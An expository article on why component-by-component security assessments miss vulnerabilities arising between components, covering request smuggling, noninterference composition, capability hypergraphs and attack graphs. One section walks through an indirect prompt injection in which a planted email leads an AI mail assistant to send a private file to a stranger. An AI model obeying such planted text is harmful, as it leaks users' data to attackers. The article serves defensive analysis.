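# How security assessments miss vulnerabilities that arise between the components of AI systems

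## Security assessments, learned components and interaction vulnerabilities

A security assessment systematically examines how well a computer system resists attack. Nearly every such system consists of components, which are parts such as a parser, a database or a web server that engineers can specify, replace and test separately. Many newer systems also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and has no complete specification. The usual example is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text.

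Assessors often examine a system one component at a time, but some vulnerabilities arise only when components interact. Assessors' ability to find these depends a good deal on what they receive at the start and what they are permitted to test.

### Four kinds of assessment

In a penetration test, people with permission to attack a system try to break in within a limited time and report how they did it. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers who play an outsider start with little more than a list of network addresses. Those who play a malicious employee start inside the network, with the information an employee would have. Testers scan for running services and compare what they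 find with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. Then they try to exploit the possible vulnerabilities they have found. When they succeed, they usually gain more access and return to discovery. Their report describes the vulnerabilities, rates the risk and advises the client on repairs.

Scarfone and colleagues write that most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than a single one would, and one definition in NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* covers "intra or intercomponent vulnerabilities". The method's limits are practical. A database lookup finds only weaknesses that somebody has already recorded. Penetration testing is also expensive and can damage the target, so the handbook suggests that once a year may be enough.

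An attack surface analysis maps where a system could be attacked, but does not involve attacking it. NIST's entry *attack surface* defines the term as the set of points on the boundary of a system or component where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, recommends spending a few hours reading the design documents as an attacker would, then going through the source code for points of entry and exit. The resulting map counts the points by type, so a team can see that an application's risk has changed without understanding every endpoint. The count goes up when a developer adds a new kind of input, but it may not change when a developer connects two existing components behind the boundary, even though data from an old input can now reach somewhere new.

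Auditors work mainly from records. NIST defines a *security audit* as an independent review of a system's records and activities to determine whether its controls are adequate and whether the organisation follows its own policies. Under NIST's more general definition of *audit*, the auditor evaluates evidence against stated criteria, so the client learns how far it meets each one. An auditor can confirm that every server has an access list but have no criterion for checking what two servers permit in combination, though audit regimes differ on this.

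NIST's entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines AI red teaming as an organised search for weaknesses in an AI system, which testers often carry out under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. Red teamers feed hostile inputs to a model or a product built around one, then report which inputs caused failures, usually with some measure of how often. It matters a great deal whether "AI system" means the model or the whole product. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticises red teams for concentrating on the model while ignoring easier ways to achieve the same result. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends both testing components in isolation and examining how undesired behaviour may emerge from their interactions.

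### What a scope agreement fixes

Before a penetration test, the client and the testers agree on an assessment plan or on rules of engagement, which NIST describes as detailed guidelines and constraints for the test. The document authorises the testers to do things that the organisation's policies would otherwise prohibit. It lists the systems they may test, usually by network address, and the systems they may not. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database that the organisation considers too critical to risk, whose name and address go on an exclusion list. The plan also sets the hours of testing, the permitted techniques and the forbidden acts, such as creating or changing files. If part of the system is on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing.

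These precautions are sensible, but they exclude some combinations of components from the test. A tester who must leave the payroll database alone cannot follow a path into it through a reporting tool, even when that tool is in scope. The handbook also suggests testing on duplicates of production systems to reduce the danger, but testers cannot learn what a live link to a supplier permits from a duplicate that lacks the link. The problem grows for a product that combines a rented language model with several outside services, because each owner may have to agree to the test. If one refuses, the testers see only one side of a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

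### Interaction vulnerabilities

One of NIST's definitions of a vulnerability is a flaw or weakness that someone could exploit to violate a system's security policy. The flaw need not sit in one place. An interaction vulnerability needs two or more connected components and meets two conditions:

- No component breaks its own specification when tested alone.
- Replacing one component or connection with another that also meets its specification removes the problem.

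MITRE, a US non-profit, has included nearly the same idea in its public catalogue of weakness types since 2006. The entry *CWE-435*, also listed as "emergent fault", covers entities that behave correctly on their own but introduce incorrect behaviour when integrated. The theory of composition in *On Adversary Models and Compositional Security*, by Datta, Franklin and colleagues, starts from the same observation.

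An interaction vulnerability differs from an ordinary defect in that testing each component alone does not reveal it. If a program copies input into memory without checking its length, a tester who has only that program can demonstrate the flaw. SQL injection is also an ordinary defect, although the flaw is in a web application and the damage occurs in a database. The application pastes a visitor's text into a database query, and the database runs whatever commands the text contains. The database is working as designed, but the application has failed to check its input. Testing the application against the requirement that visitors' text must not alter queries would expose the failure.

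The replacement test checks whether a problem depends on a particular combination of components. If a company's policy gives every employee access to payroll data, replacing the web server does not remove that access, because the fault is in the policy alone.

An exploit chain uses several weaknesses in sequence. A tester might log in with a default password and then use a flaw in the operating system to become an administrator. Neither weakness alone would have given as much access, but each belongs in a report on its own component, and repairing either one breaks the chain. Testing each component separately can find every weakness in the chain and still underrate the danger they pose together. When a vulnerability arises purely from the interaction between components, such testing has no individual weakness to find. Real attacks can combine component weaknesses with interaction vulnerabilities.

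MITRE restricts its term to products that behave according to specification, but acknowledges that the distinction is less clear where common practice departs from the standard or no standard exists. It describes these weaknesses as under-studied. It also advises against labelling real vulnerabilities as CWE-435 because the entry is too abstract, so searching public vulnerability records for that label will not give a usable count.

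### HTTP request smuggling

Request smuggling is a good test of the definition because it involves no AI and the servers concerned have a written standard. Large websites often put a front-end server between their visitors and the back-end server that produces the pages. The front end sends requests from many visitors over one shared connection, one after another. HTTP/1.1, a widely used version of the web's protocol, puts no marker between requests, so the back end has to determine where each one ends from the request itself.

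A request can state the length of its body in two main ways. A Content-Length field gives the number of bytes. A Transfer-Encoding field can indicate that the body will arrive in chunks, each with its own size, ending with a chunk of size zero. The standard, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9112*, explains that a message might contain both because early software sometimes added an estimated Content-Length for progress bars. The standard therefore lets Transfer-Encoding override Content-Length. But an old back end that supports only HTTP/1.0 ignores Transfer-Encoding and uses Content-Length.

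An attacker can send a request in which two fields imply different lengths. The front end forwards it as one request, but the back end stops reading earlier and treats the leftover bytes as the start of the next request, which belongs to another visitor. According to MITRE's *CWE-444*, an attacker can use this to get a request past a firewall, or to make a cache store the wrong page under an address and serve it to everyone who asks for that address.

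Strictly speaking, the front end is at fault in that version. The standard requires it to remove the Content-Length field and process the chunks before forwarding such a message. A front end that skips this step violates the standard, and someone testing it alone can detect the violation.

James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, found a clearer case in 2025. His paper *HTTP/1.1 must die* describes a server that did not accept two bare line-feed characters as the end of a request's headers. This poses no danger to visitors who reach the server directly. The standard, *RFC 9112*, allows but does not require a recipient to treat a single line feed as the end of a line. If a front end does so, the server behind it becomes exploitable, because the front end treats the headers as finished while the server keeps reading. Both comply with the standard on this point. *Request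 Smuggling*, part of the documentation of a project that tests web servers, lists some of the project's tests as unscored because the standard permits more than one interpretation.

The replacement condition also holds. Kettle reports that this class of attack nearly disappears when the front end connects to the back end over HTTP/2, which has a built-in message length. This changes the connection without requiring either server to be replaced.

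Kettle also argues that six years of defences have mostly blocked the familiar probes, so a site can pass the usual test and remain vulnerable. Another researcher, Wannes Verwimp, was examining one customer's site when he stumbled on a smuggling flaw inside the network of Cloudflare, a company that runs front-end servers for other people's websites. The flaw exposed more than 24 million sites, and Cloudflare patched it within hours of the report. Kettle thinks bug bounty programmes are unlikely to pay much for findings about a single server's quirk, however, because the danger is theoretical until somebody pairs that server with the wrong front end.

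### An assistant that reads mail, opens files and sends messages

An AI office assistant that can read a user's mail, open files and send messages is an example of an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions such as opening a file. The developer might write the tools or obtain them from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. The user might also install a skill, a bundle of instructions and scripts that gives the agent a further ability, such as filing expense claims.

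Suppose a stranger sends the user an email containing a sentence that asks the AI assistant to send a certain file to a certain address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the mail tool correctly returns the full message. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and calls the file tool, which opens a file the user is authorized to open. The model then calls the messaging tool, which sends the file to the address it was given, so the stranger now has the file.

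This is a prompt injection, which is text in the data a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. *Skill-Inject* (2026) calls an injection direct when users write the text and indirect when, as here, a third party plants it in material that the victim encounters during normal work. Web pages and tool outputs can contain planted text, as emails can.

The assistant is also a confused deputy. This is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Confused deputies existed long before language models. Scarfone and colleagues describe privileged programs that change the permissions on files. A user who isn't allowed to change a system file creates a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, and aims it at the system file. The privileged program then follows the link and alters the protected file.

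Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The danger in the mail assistant example also depends on what the tools allow. If the developer restricts the messaging tool to addresses inside the company, this attack fails, even though the model still follows the planted sentence. All three tools would pass their own tests, but it is much less clear whether the model would.

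### Is the model defective, or the connection?

A tester can check a web server against *RFC 9112*, but no comparable document exists for a language model. Testers therefore have no firm basis for judging whether a system that includes one meets the condition that no component breaks its specification.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) argues that the fault lies in the model. Developers give a model standing instructions, called the system prompt, and expect it to rank them above anything in a user's message or a document. That ranking is a partial specification, and injections succeed because models do not follow it perfectly. Attacks that extract the system prompt fit this view well, since they need no tools. The paper cites Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), who examined 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users configure) and found 92.2% vulnerable to such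 extraction. If the model is at fault, the mail assistant contains a defective component, and red teaming the model should find the defect.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to the connection, because instructions and data reach the model through a single channel with no structural boundary between them. The same flaw made SQL injection possible. Database developers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of a query before the visitor's text goes in. Natural language has no grammar that allows the same fix, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper concludes that instructions and data have to be separated outside the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, traces the vulnerability to the design choice that makes agents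 powerful, which is that any text in the model's context window (the material it can draw on at one time) can influence its next action. On this account, the mail assistant's model works as its makers intended, and the mistake was to connect it to both strangers' mail and an unrestricted messaging tool.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous for defenders, because they may expect an equally thorough fix. The comparison also does not settle where the blame lies. SQL injection counts as a defect of the web application because there is a known correct way to build a query, and nobody has found the equivalent for a prompt.

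Any count of the vulnerabilities that assessments miss depends on how prompt injection is classified. Someone who treats every prompt injection as a model defect will find few interaction vulnerabilities in AI products and will fault the model tests. Someone who attributes the injections to the connection between components will find many, and will fault the lack of tests on the whole system.

The two readings are closer when the specification is a rate. Suppose a developer requires the model to ignore planted instructions in at least 99% of trials, and it passes with 99.5%. If a stranger sends 200 emails and each has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one does, the file leaves the company even though every component met its specification. If the developer had required 100%, the same model would have failed when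 tested alone, and the problem would count as a component defect. However, *SoK* reports broad agreement that prompt injection can be contained but not, in any practical sense, solved. A requirement that no available model can meet does not distinguish sound models from faulty ones. This is a good reason to classify attacks that depend on the agent's tools as interaction vulnerabilities, and to reserve the term "model defect" for failures that testing the model alone would fully reveal, such as a leaked system prompt.

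## Theory: when secure components make an insecure system

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that secure components can form an insecure system. To prove it, they needed a definition of security that applies in the same way to a single component and to the whole system. For confidentiality, the usual starting point is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982.

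### Noninterference

The definition of noninterference divides users into High users, who may see secrets, and Low users, who may not. A system satisfies noninterference if nothing the High users do changes what the Low users see.

UC Davis' *Lecture 12* (2026), from a university course on computer security, gives a formal version. In slightly simpler notation, take any sequence of commands c. Let purge(c) be the same sequence without the High users' commands, and let low(c) be everything a Low user sees when the system runs c from its starting state. The system is noninterfering if

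low(c) = low(purge(c)) for every c.

The lecture's example is a machine that stores one High bit and one Low bit. The command xor1 flips a bit and xor0 leaves it alone. In one version, every command acts on both bits. The Low bit starts at 1. Heidi, a High user, issues xor0, then Lucy, a Low user, issues xor1, then Heidi issues xor1. Lucy sees the Low bit after each command, so she sees 1, 0, 1. Without Heidi's commands she would see only a 0, so Heidi interferes with her. If the designer changes the machine so that each user's commands affect and display only that user's bit, Lucy sees 0 whatever Heidi does, and the machine is noninterfering.

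Nobody can try every sequence of commands, so proofs rely on an "unwinding theorem", which reduces the work to three checks on single commands. Two states are alike if a Low user cannot tell them apart. First, a Low user's command must give the same output in alike states. Second, running the same command in two alike states must produce two alike states. Third, a High user's command must leave the system in a state that a Low user cannot tell from the previous one. As UC Davis notes, passing these checks establishes that the design is secure, but the implementation may still leak.

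A violation shows up only when someone compares runs. Lucy's 1, 0, 1 and her single 0 each look ordinary alone. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) shows that several versions of noninterference for systems with unpredictable behaviour are properties of the whole set of runs a system can produce, and that no list of permitted runs can express them. This is a problem for penetration testers, who usually look for one run in which something plainly forbidden happens.

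### Three programs and a full buffer

The simplest counterexample in the lecture involves three programs. Louie and Dewey are Low, and Hughie is High. Louie and Dewey each send messages to Hughie through a separate buffer that holds one message. A program that tries to write to a full buffer has to wait. The leak of one secret bit goes like this:

1. Louie and Dewey each send Hughie a message, which fills both buffers.
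2. Each tries to send a second message and has to wait.
3. Hughie reads the secret bit. If it is 0, Hughie takes the message out of Louie's buffer. If it is 1, Hughie takes the one out of Dewey's.
4. The program whose buffer now has room finishes sending and goes on to its next instruction. For Louie this is to write 0 where anyone can read it, and for Dewey it is to write 1. The other program is still waiting.

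The public output now equals the secret bit, even though each program is noninterfering by itself. Hughie cannot reveal anything because it has no outputs, and Louie and Dewey have nothing secret to reveal because they have no inputs. The replacement condition for an interaction vulnerability also holds, because with buffers of unlimited size, Louie and Dewey would never wait, and both would write their bits whatever the secret was.

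Louie arguably does have an input, because it can detect when its buffer is full. If the specification had listed that signal as something Hughie controls, Louie would have failed its own test. An assessor might miss the leak in practice because people who document a component usually list the data it receives, but rarely the ways another component can make it wait.

### Cat and dog

Another counterexample does not depend on an unlisted signal. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) presents generalised noninterference, a version for systems that make unpredictable choices, where Goguen and Meseguer's definition does not work directly. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) describes it informally: after inserting or deleting some High inputs in any possible run, it must be possible to turn the result back into a valid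 run by changing only High outputs. A Low user can then never rule out any particular set of High inputs from the events they see.

In *Lecture #16*, Bishop (2009) calls McCullough's two systems cat and dog. Cat receives secret messages and can send any number of them. At some point it stops counting these messages and produces two public outputs, a signal called stop_count and a bit. The bit is 0 if the total number of secret messages cat has received and sent is even, and 1 if it is odd. Dog does the same, except that it stops counting when it receives stop_count from its neighbour.

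Suppose cat has received three secret messages and sent one. The total is four, so its bit is 0. If cat had received a fourth message, it could also have sent a second, making the total six and leaving the bit at 0. An observer who cannot see what cat sends therefore learns nothing from the bit about what cat received. The same reasoning applies to dog, so both satisfy generalised noninterference.

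Now connect them. All of cat's secret messages go to dog, all of dog's go to cat, and cat's stop_count goes to dog. Let E be the number of secret messages that cat receives from outside, and let S be the number that pass between cat and dog in either direction. Assume that dog receives nothing secret from anywhere else and that no message is still on its way when the counting stops. Then:

- cat's bit is the parity of E + S
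- dog's bit is the parity of S

The bits are equal if E is even and different if E is odd. With E = 1 and S = 4, for example, cat publishes 1 and dog publishes 0. A Low user who sees both bits learns whether the number of secret messages from outside was odd. If at most one could have arrived, the user knows whether one did.

The correction that protected each system no longer works. If one more secret message reaches cat, cat can keep its own bit unchanged by sending an extra message to dog, but this changes dog's count. Dog can correct that by sending an extra message back, but this changes cat's count, so no number of extra messages corrects both bits.

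The leak is only one bit, and nobody would build these systems for a practical purpose, but the mechanism is quite general. Cat's bit was safe to publish because outsiders couldn't tell how many messages cat had sent, and dog's bit gives them information about that number.

### Conditions that survive connection

McCullough also proposed a stronger condition, restrictiveness, and McLean reports that it is preserved under general "hookup", in which each component can exchange messages with the other and with the outside world. Under restrictiveness, a system must conceal a High input even if a Low input follows before the system can send a balancing message. Dog fails this test because, if stop_count arrives immediately after a secret message, dog has to publish its bit with the count as it stands.

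Designers can also keep the weaker condition and restrict how components are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, meaning that no component's output can return to it, even through other components. They also gave a method of composition that preserves the property when there is feedback. In the example, suppose dog's secret messages go to an outside recipient instead of to cat. An extra message into cat leads to an extra message from cat to dog, and then to one from dog to the recipient. Both counts have then gone up by two, so both bits are unchanged and no further corrections are needed.

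McLean worked out which conditions still hold when systems are connected in different ways. In a cascade, one system's output goes into the next. With feedback, some of the second system's output also returns to the first. The table covers connections between two systems that satisfy the same condition.

| Condition | What it requires | Survives a cascade | Survives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible High activity can occur alongside any possible Low activity | Yes | Yes |
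| Noninference | Deleting all High events from a run leaves a possible run | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised noninference | Every run has a counterpart with the same Low events and no High inputs | Yes | Depends on the systems |
| Generalised noninterference | Changes to High inputs need only changes to High outputs to give a valid run | Yes | Depends on the systems |

A security condition can survive every form of composition and still be a poor one to adopt. Separability rules out a system that copies public events into a secret archive, even though this tells Low users nothing. Noninference also rules out the archive and, as McLean points out, lets some High inputs influence Low outputs. Zakinthinos and Lee's perfect security property is a better compromise. It permits the archive, blocks every flow from High to Low and survives composition. They proved that no weaker condition blocks every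 such flow. Cat lacks the property because its bit reveals something about its High inputs and outputs taken together.

"Every flow" has a technical meaning here, because these conditions consider which outputs are possible, not how probable they are. Suppose a component publishes the true value of a secret bit 99% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. The component can pass because both outputs are possible for either value of the secret, even though an observer would guess the secret correctly 99% of the time. This gap is serious for language models, which usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution.

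A supplier could also introduce a leak by updating a component, even if the new version meets a specification that satisfies these conditions. A specification that allows any behavior satisfies them trivially, because every Low observation is compatible with every secret. A component that always copies its High input to its Low output meets that specification. McLean uses this example to show that a correct implementation of a secure specification need not be secure.

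Cryptographers have their own composition guarantee, universal composability, which Ran Canetti published in 2001. They first describe an ideal version of a task. In the ideal version of key agreement, for example, a trusted party might give both sides the same random number. A real protocol is secure if, for every attacker against it, there is a simulated attacker against the ideal version such that no outside program can distinguish the two cases. The outside program chooses the inputs, reads the outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout, so it can represent anything else running at the same time. Canetti proved that a protocol that is secure in this sense can replace the ideal version inside any larger protocol without losing security.

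This guarantee is also hard to obtain. Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed in 2001 that two parties cannot achieve a universally composable commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, without some trusted setup, which weaker definitions of security do not require. The basic theorem also assumes that protocols do not share secrets such as keys, and protocols that do share them need a separate proof. Applying the method to a language model would require specifying the ideal version of a general-purpose assistant, which nobody knows how to do.

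### A condition that practical tools enforce

Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* lists six tools that check programs for leaks of secret data by enforcing progress-insensitive noninterference: JSFlow, Paragon, sequential LIO, Jif, FlowCaml and SPARK Examiner. Under this condition, a secret must not change the content of public output, but it may determine whether the program produces any. This exception makes programs with loops easier to handle.

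They show with two short programs that the condition can fail when programs that satisfy it are combined. Program A reads a secret number and publishes 0 if the number is even and nothing if it is odd. Program B always publishes 1. Both programs satisfy the condition. A does so because its secret affects only whether the output appears.

When the programs run side by side under a fair scheduler, which eventually gives each one a turn, the public record can read 0, 1 if the secret is even, but can only read 1 if it is odd. These records differ in their first entry, which the condition forbids. The problem disappears with an unfair scheduler, because it can hold B back forever when the secret is odd. The record then stays empty, which counts only as a lack of progress.

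B satisfies even the stricter version of the condition, so one weak component is enough to make the combination fail the condition. But anyone who sees A publish a 0 knows that the secret is even, whether or not B is present. Combining the components turns a leak that the condition allows into one that it prohibits. A company that certifies each component with such a tool therefore cannot assume that the certificate covers the combination, though the example does not show that the combination leaks much more information.

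The stricter version, progress-sensitive noninterference, also forbids secrets from affecting progress. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove that this property is preserved when components are combined, under both fair and unfair schedulers. The property is lost if a component's output goes straight back into the same component in a single step, but adding a buffer to the loop solves this. A check on individual components can therefore guarantee something about the whole system if the check is strict enough and the engineers know how they will connect the components.

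### Capability hypergraphs

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents and covers what a system can do instead of what it reveals. A capability is anything a system can do, such as query a database or book a flight. A rule (S, T) means that a system with all the capabilities in S also gains those in T. A set of such rules is a directed hypergraph, which is like an ordinary graph except that one arrow can start from several points at once.

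The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that A eventually leads to. The computation starts with C₀ = A. Each step takes every rule whose preconditions are all in Cᵢ and adds its results to get Cᵢ₊₁, until a step adds nothing new. A is safe when cl(A) contains no member of F, the set of forbidden capabilities.

Spera's central theorem is that the union of two safe sets may be unsafe. The proof is an example with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f:

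- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe

Suppose a mail assistant can read strangers' mail, open private files and send messages outside the company. If theft by email requires all three capabilities, then each capability is safe alone and so is each pair, and an assessor who tests every pair but no larger group will miss the danger. Testing groups of three takes much more work, since 20 tools form 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three.

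Spera concedes that the failure "is not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have had equivalent results about rules with several preconditions since at least the 1970s, and security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. Spera's claimed contribution is to state the problem precisely for AI agents and provide ways to compute the answer.

For confidentiality, some properties that can be checked one component at a time do guarantee security for the whole system. Restrictiveness and progress-sensitive noninterference are two examples, and they contradict Spera's claim that an architecture whose components pass separate checks has no formal guarantee for the whole system, however carefully people design the components. Even in Spera's model, a rule that no component may hold u₁ would keep f out of reach. The rule would be crude and might remove some useful functions,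 but an assessor could check it one component at a time.

Spera also argues that the failure cannot occur in an ordinary graph, where each arrow has one starting point, but this holds only if all the rules are fixed before components are combined. Suppose one component can turn s into m, and another can turn m into t. Neither can get from s to t alone, but together they can, even though no rule needs two preconditions. Real components often combine this way, because each one adds its own rules.

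Two of the supporting theorems are wrong. One states that adding capabilities has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. But in the paper's own example, adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to {u₁} gains two. These increasing returns are what make the combination dangerous. Spera's guarantee for a method of choosing capabilities one by one depends on this theorem, so it fails too.

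The other theorem concerns minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if they lose any one member. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set B is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast solution. The claim could be true only if P = NP, because there is a fast way to check. One can compute the closure of B to confirm that B is unsafe, then remove each member in turn and confirm that the remainder is safe, which takes |B| + 1 fast closure computations.

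Assessors can therefore check a suspicious combination with little computation. Listing every minimal unsafe set is harder because there can be so many. If a forbidden result requires 20 steps, and each step can use either of its own two capabilities, the 40 capabilities give 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, which is more than a million.

Spera examined 900 records, drawn from two public benchmarks, of AI systems using several tools. In 42.6% of the records (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other), at least one step needed two or more earlier results together. Most such steps may be harmless, as in Spera's example of a travel itinerary that requires both a flight booking and a hotel booking. These figures don't measure how often such steps lead to anything forbidden.

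A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), loses this distinction. The original paper reports that in 38.2% of the relevant cases, a simple planner took steps before all their preconditions were met. The follow-up describes each of these errors as two safe sets combining to reach something forbidden. But a planner that tries to issue an itinerary before booking the hotel has made a mistake without gaining a forbidden capability.

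The model's most important limitation is that somebody has to supply the rules. Once an assessor has written down that u₁ and u₂ together give f, a computer can find every way to obtain both, but the theorem does not help the assessor discover that rule. Adding a capability also can never make an unsafe system safe in the model, so a designer who adds a human approval step has to represent it by deleting or rewriting rules.

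### Attack graphs and MulVAL

The follow-up paper's main result is that capability hypergraphs are equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from facts and rules. The three-element example becomes the single rule "if p₁ and p₂, then q". Two decades earlier, network security researchers were using Datalog to find combinations of weaknesses.

They present the results as attack graphs, which show how an attacker could get from a starting position to a goal. Some early tools for producing these graphs explored every state a network could be in, which soon becomes impractical because 30 facts that can each be true or false allow about a billion states. In 2005, Xinming Ou, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel published MulVAL, which instead records each fact once and uses rules to derive new ones. It assumes, as Spera does, that an attacker never loses a capability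 by gaining another.

MulVAL starts with facts from vulnerability scanners, machines' settings and firewall rules. A typical rule says that an attacker can run code on a machine if the machine offers a network service, the program behind the service has a known flaw that permits remote attacks, and the attacker can reach the service over the network. The conclusion becomes a new fact, which may satisfy the conditions of another rule.

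Suppose a company has a web server with such a flaw. A file server lets the web server write to a shared folder, and an employee's workstation runs programs from that folder. MulVAL can derive that an attacker on the internet can run code on the web server, that the attacker can then replace a program in the folder, and that the workstation will run the replacement. Only the first step uses a software flaw, while the other two use settings that might look reasonable to anyone reviewing one machine at a time.

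Attack graphs can therefore find vulnerabilities that component-by-component assessment misses, but only if their rules cover the interaction between the components. Before researchers discovered HTTP request smuggling, an analyst could have listed every web server in a network and how each one parsed requests, and MulVAL would have derived nothing from the mismatch because it had no rule for it.

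For a conventional component, the rule is often easy to write. If an attacker can send queries to a database as a certain user, the attacker can read whatever that user can read. The equivalent rule for a language model would start with "if the attacker's text reaches the model", and it is unclear how it should end. There are several ways to write it, none of them satisfactory:

- The rule can assume the worst, so that any text the model reads may cause any tool call the model can make. This is a sound basis for restricting an agent's tools, and information-flow defences for agents rely on a similar assumption. But it gives the same warning for a model that obeys planted instructions half the time and one that almost never does.
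- The rule can apply only to wordings that have worked before. Then it misses new wordings, which attackers can produce without limit.
- The rule can carry a probability. The probability depends on the wording, on whatever else the model is reading and on the model's version. An attacker will also try many wordings and keep the best, so the success rate on a fixed set of test emails may be much too low.

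The rule's conclusion is also harder to state for a model. After an attack on a web server, an analyst can usually state which account the attacker controls. After a prompt injection, the model might call one tool and refuse to call another, or include the planted instruction in a summary that a second agent reads. Spera's open problems include rules that apply only some of the time and learning rules from records of past behaviour. Records of ordinary use would be a poor source, because they do not contain dangerous combinations that nobody has tried yet.

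### The attack surface metric

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed a way to put numbers on an attack surface. They consider three kinds of resource that an attacker can use: methods that receive data from outside or send data out (M), communication channels (C) and stored data that an untrusted person can affect or read (D). For each resource, an analyst estimates the damage an attacker could do with it and the effort of gaining access to it. The ratio is r = damage potential ÷ effort. The attack surface is then a list of three sums:

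⟨ Σ r(m) for m in M, Σ r(c) for c in C, Σ r(d) for d in D ⟩

For methods, the analyst estimates the damage from the privileges the method runs with, and the effort from the access rights needed to call it. The following values for the mail assistant are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Method | Damage potential | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive mail (open to anyone) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
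| Open a file (requires a login) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Send a message (requires a login) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The methods' ratios add up to 7. If the system also has a channel open to the internet with a ratio of 1, a channel for logged-in users with a ratio of 0.5, and a stored mailbox with a ratio of 0.5, its attack surface is ⟨7, 1.5, 0.5⟩.

Two products could have these same methods but connect them differently. In one, the three functions are separate and the user operates each by hand. In the other, a language model reads the mail and can call the other two functions. Only the second product allows a stranger to steal a file by email, but both score ⟨7, 1.5, 0.5⟩. The metric adds up what each resource contributes by itself, so it has no term for a danger that exists only when an attacker uses two of them together.

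An analyst who knew about the danger could include it in the score. Since a stranger's email can now cause the model to open files and send messages, the effort for both methods arguably falls from 2 to 1. Each ratio then rises from 2 to 4, and the total for methods rises from 7 to 11. Manadhata and Wing's definition also covers methods that receive outside data indirectly, through other methods, so a new internal connection can add a method to the list. It adds none here because all three methods are already on the list. Either way, the score can reflect the path only after the analyst has traced it.

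Adding a term for every pair of methods would not fully solve the problem. Somebody would have to estimate the danger of each pair, and the pairs would still miss the theft by email, which needs all three methods. The metric is more useful for its original purpose of comparing similar systems or successive versions of one system.

### Possible, but how common?

Researchers designed the examples of Louie and Dewey, cat and dog, and the set {u₁, u₂} to fail. The examples prove that a component-by-component assessment can pass every part of an insecure system, but they don't show how often this happens. CPS-VO's *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*, a research project's description of its aims, states that attacks on interactions between components have appeared in web browsers, network protocols and system software, but it gives no count. More theory would not provide the rate, because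 it depends on which components people connect and what they allow those components to do. Estimating it requires observations of real systems, such as counts of the published agent skills that become risky in pairs.

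## Studies of what penetration tests and other methods find

Researchers can learn what an assessment method misses by applying several methods to the same system and comparing the results. They have done this with medical records systems, nine versions of one small website and a university's live network. In each case the methods, and often the individual testers, missed many flaws that others found. It is much harder to tell how many of the missed flaws were interaction vulnerabilities.

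### Medical records systems

*A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013) compares four methods on three electronic health record systems. In systematic manual testing, the tester writes test cases and then carries them out. In exploratory manual testing, the tester improvises from experience. An automated penetration test sends malformed inputs to the running program, and static analysis searches the source code for patterns that suggest a flaw.

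The systems were OpenEMR (about 278,000 lines of code), Tolven (467,000) and PatientOS (487,000). The counts below come from *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), which reports a later repeat of the experiment on another system. The paper gives the hours for exploratory testing, and the other hours are calculated from its counts and hourly rates.

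| Method | OpenEMR | Tolven | PatientOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual testing | 63 in 115 hours | 36 in 38 hours | 37 in 67 hours |
| Exploratory manual testing | 12 in 30 hours | 0 in 15 hours | 1 in 14 hours |
| Automated penetration test | 710 in 10 hours | 22 in 1 hour | Not applicable |
| Static analysis | 1,321 in 41 hours | 50 in 18 hours | 145 in 13 hours |

Six people shared the exploratory testing of OpenEMR, while one person tested each of the other systems.

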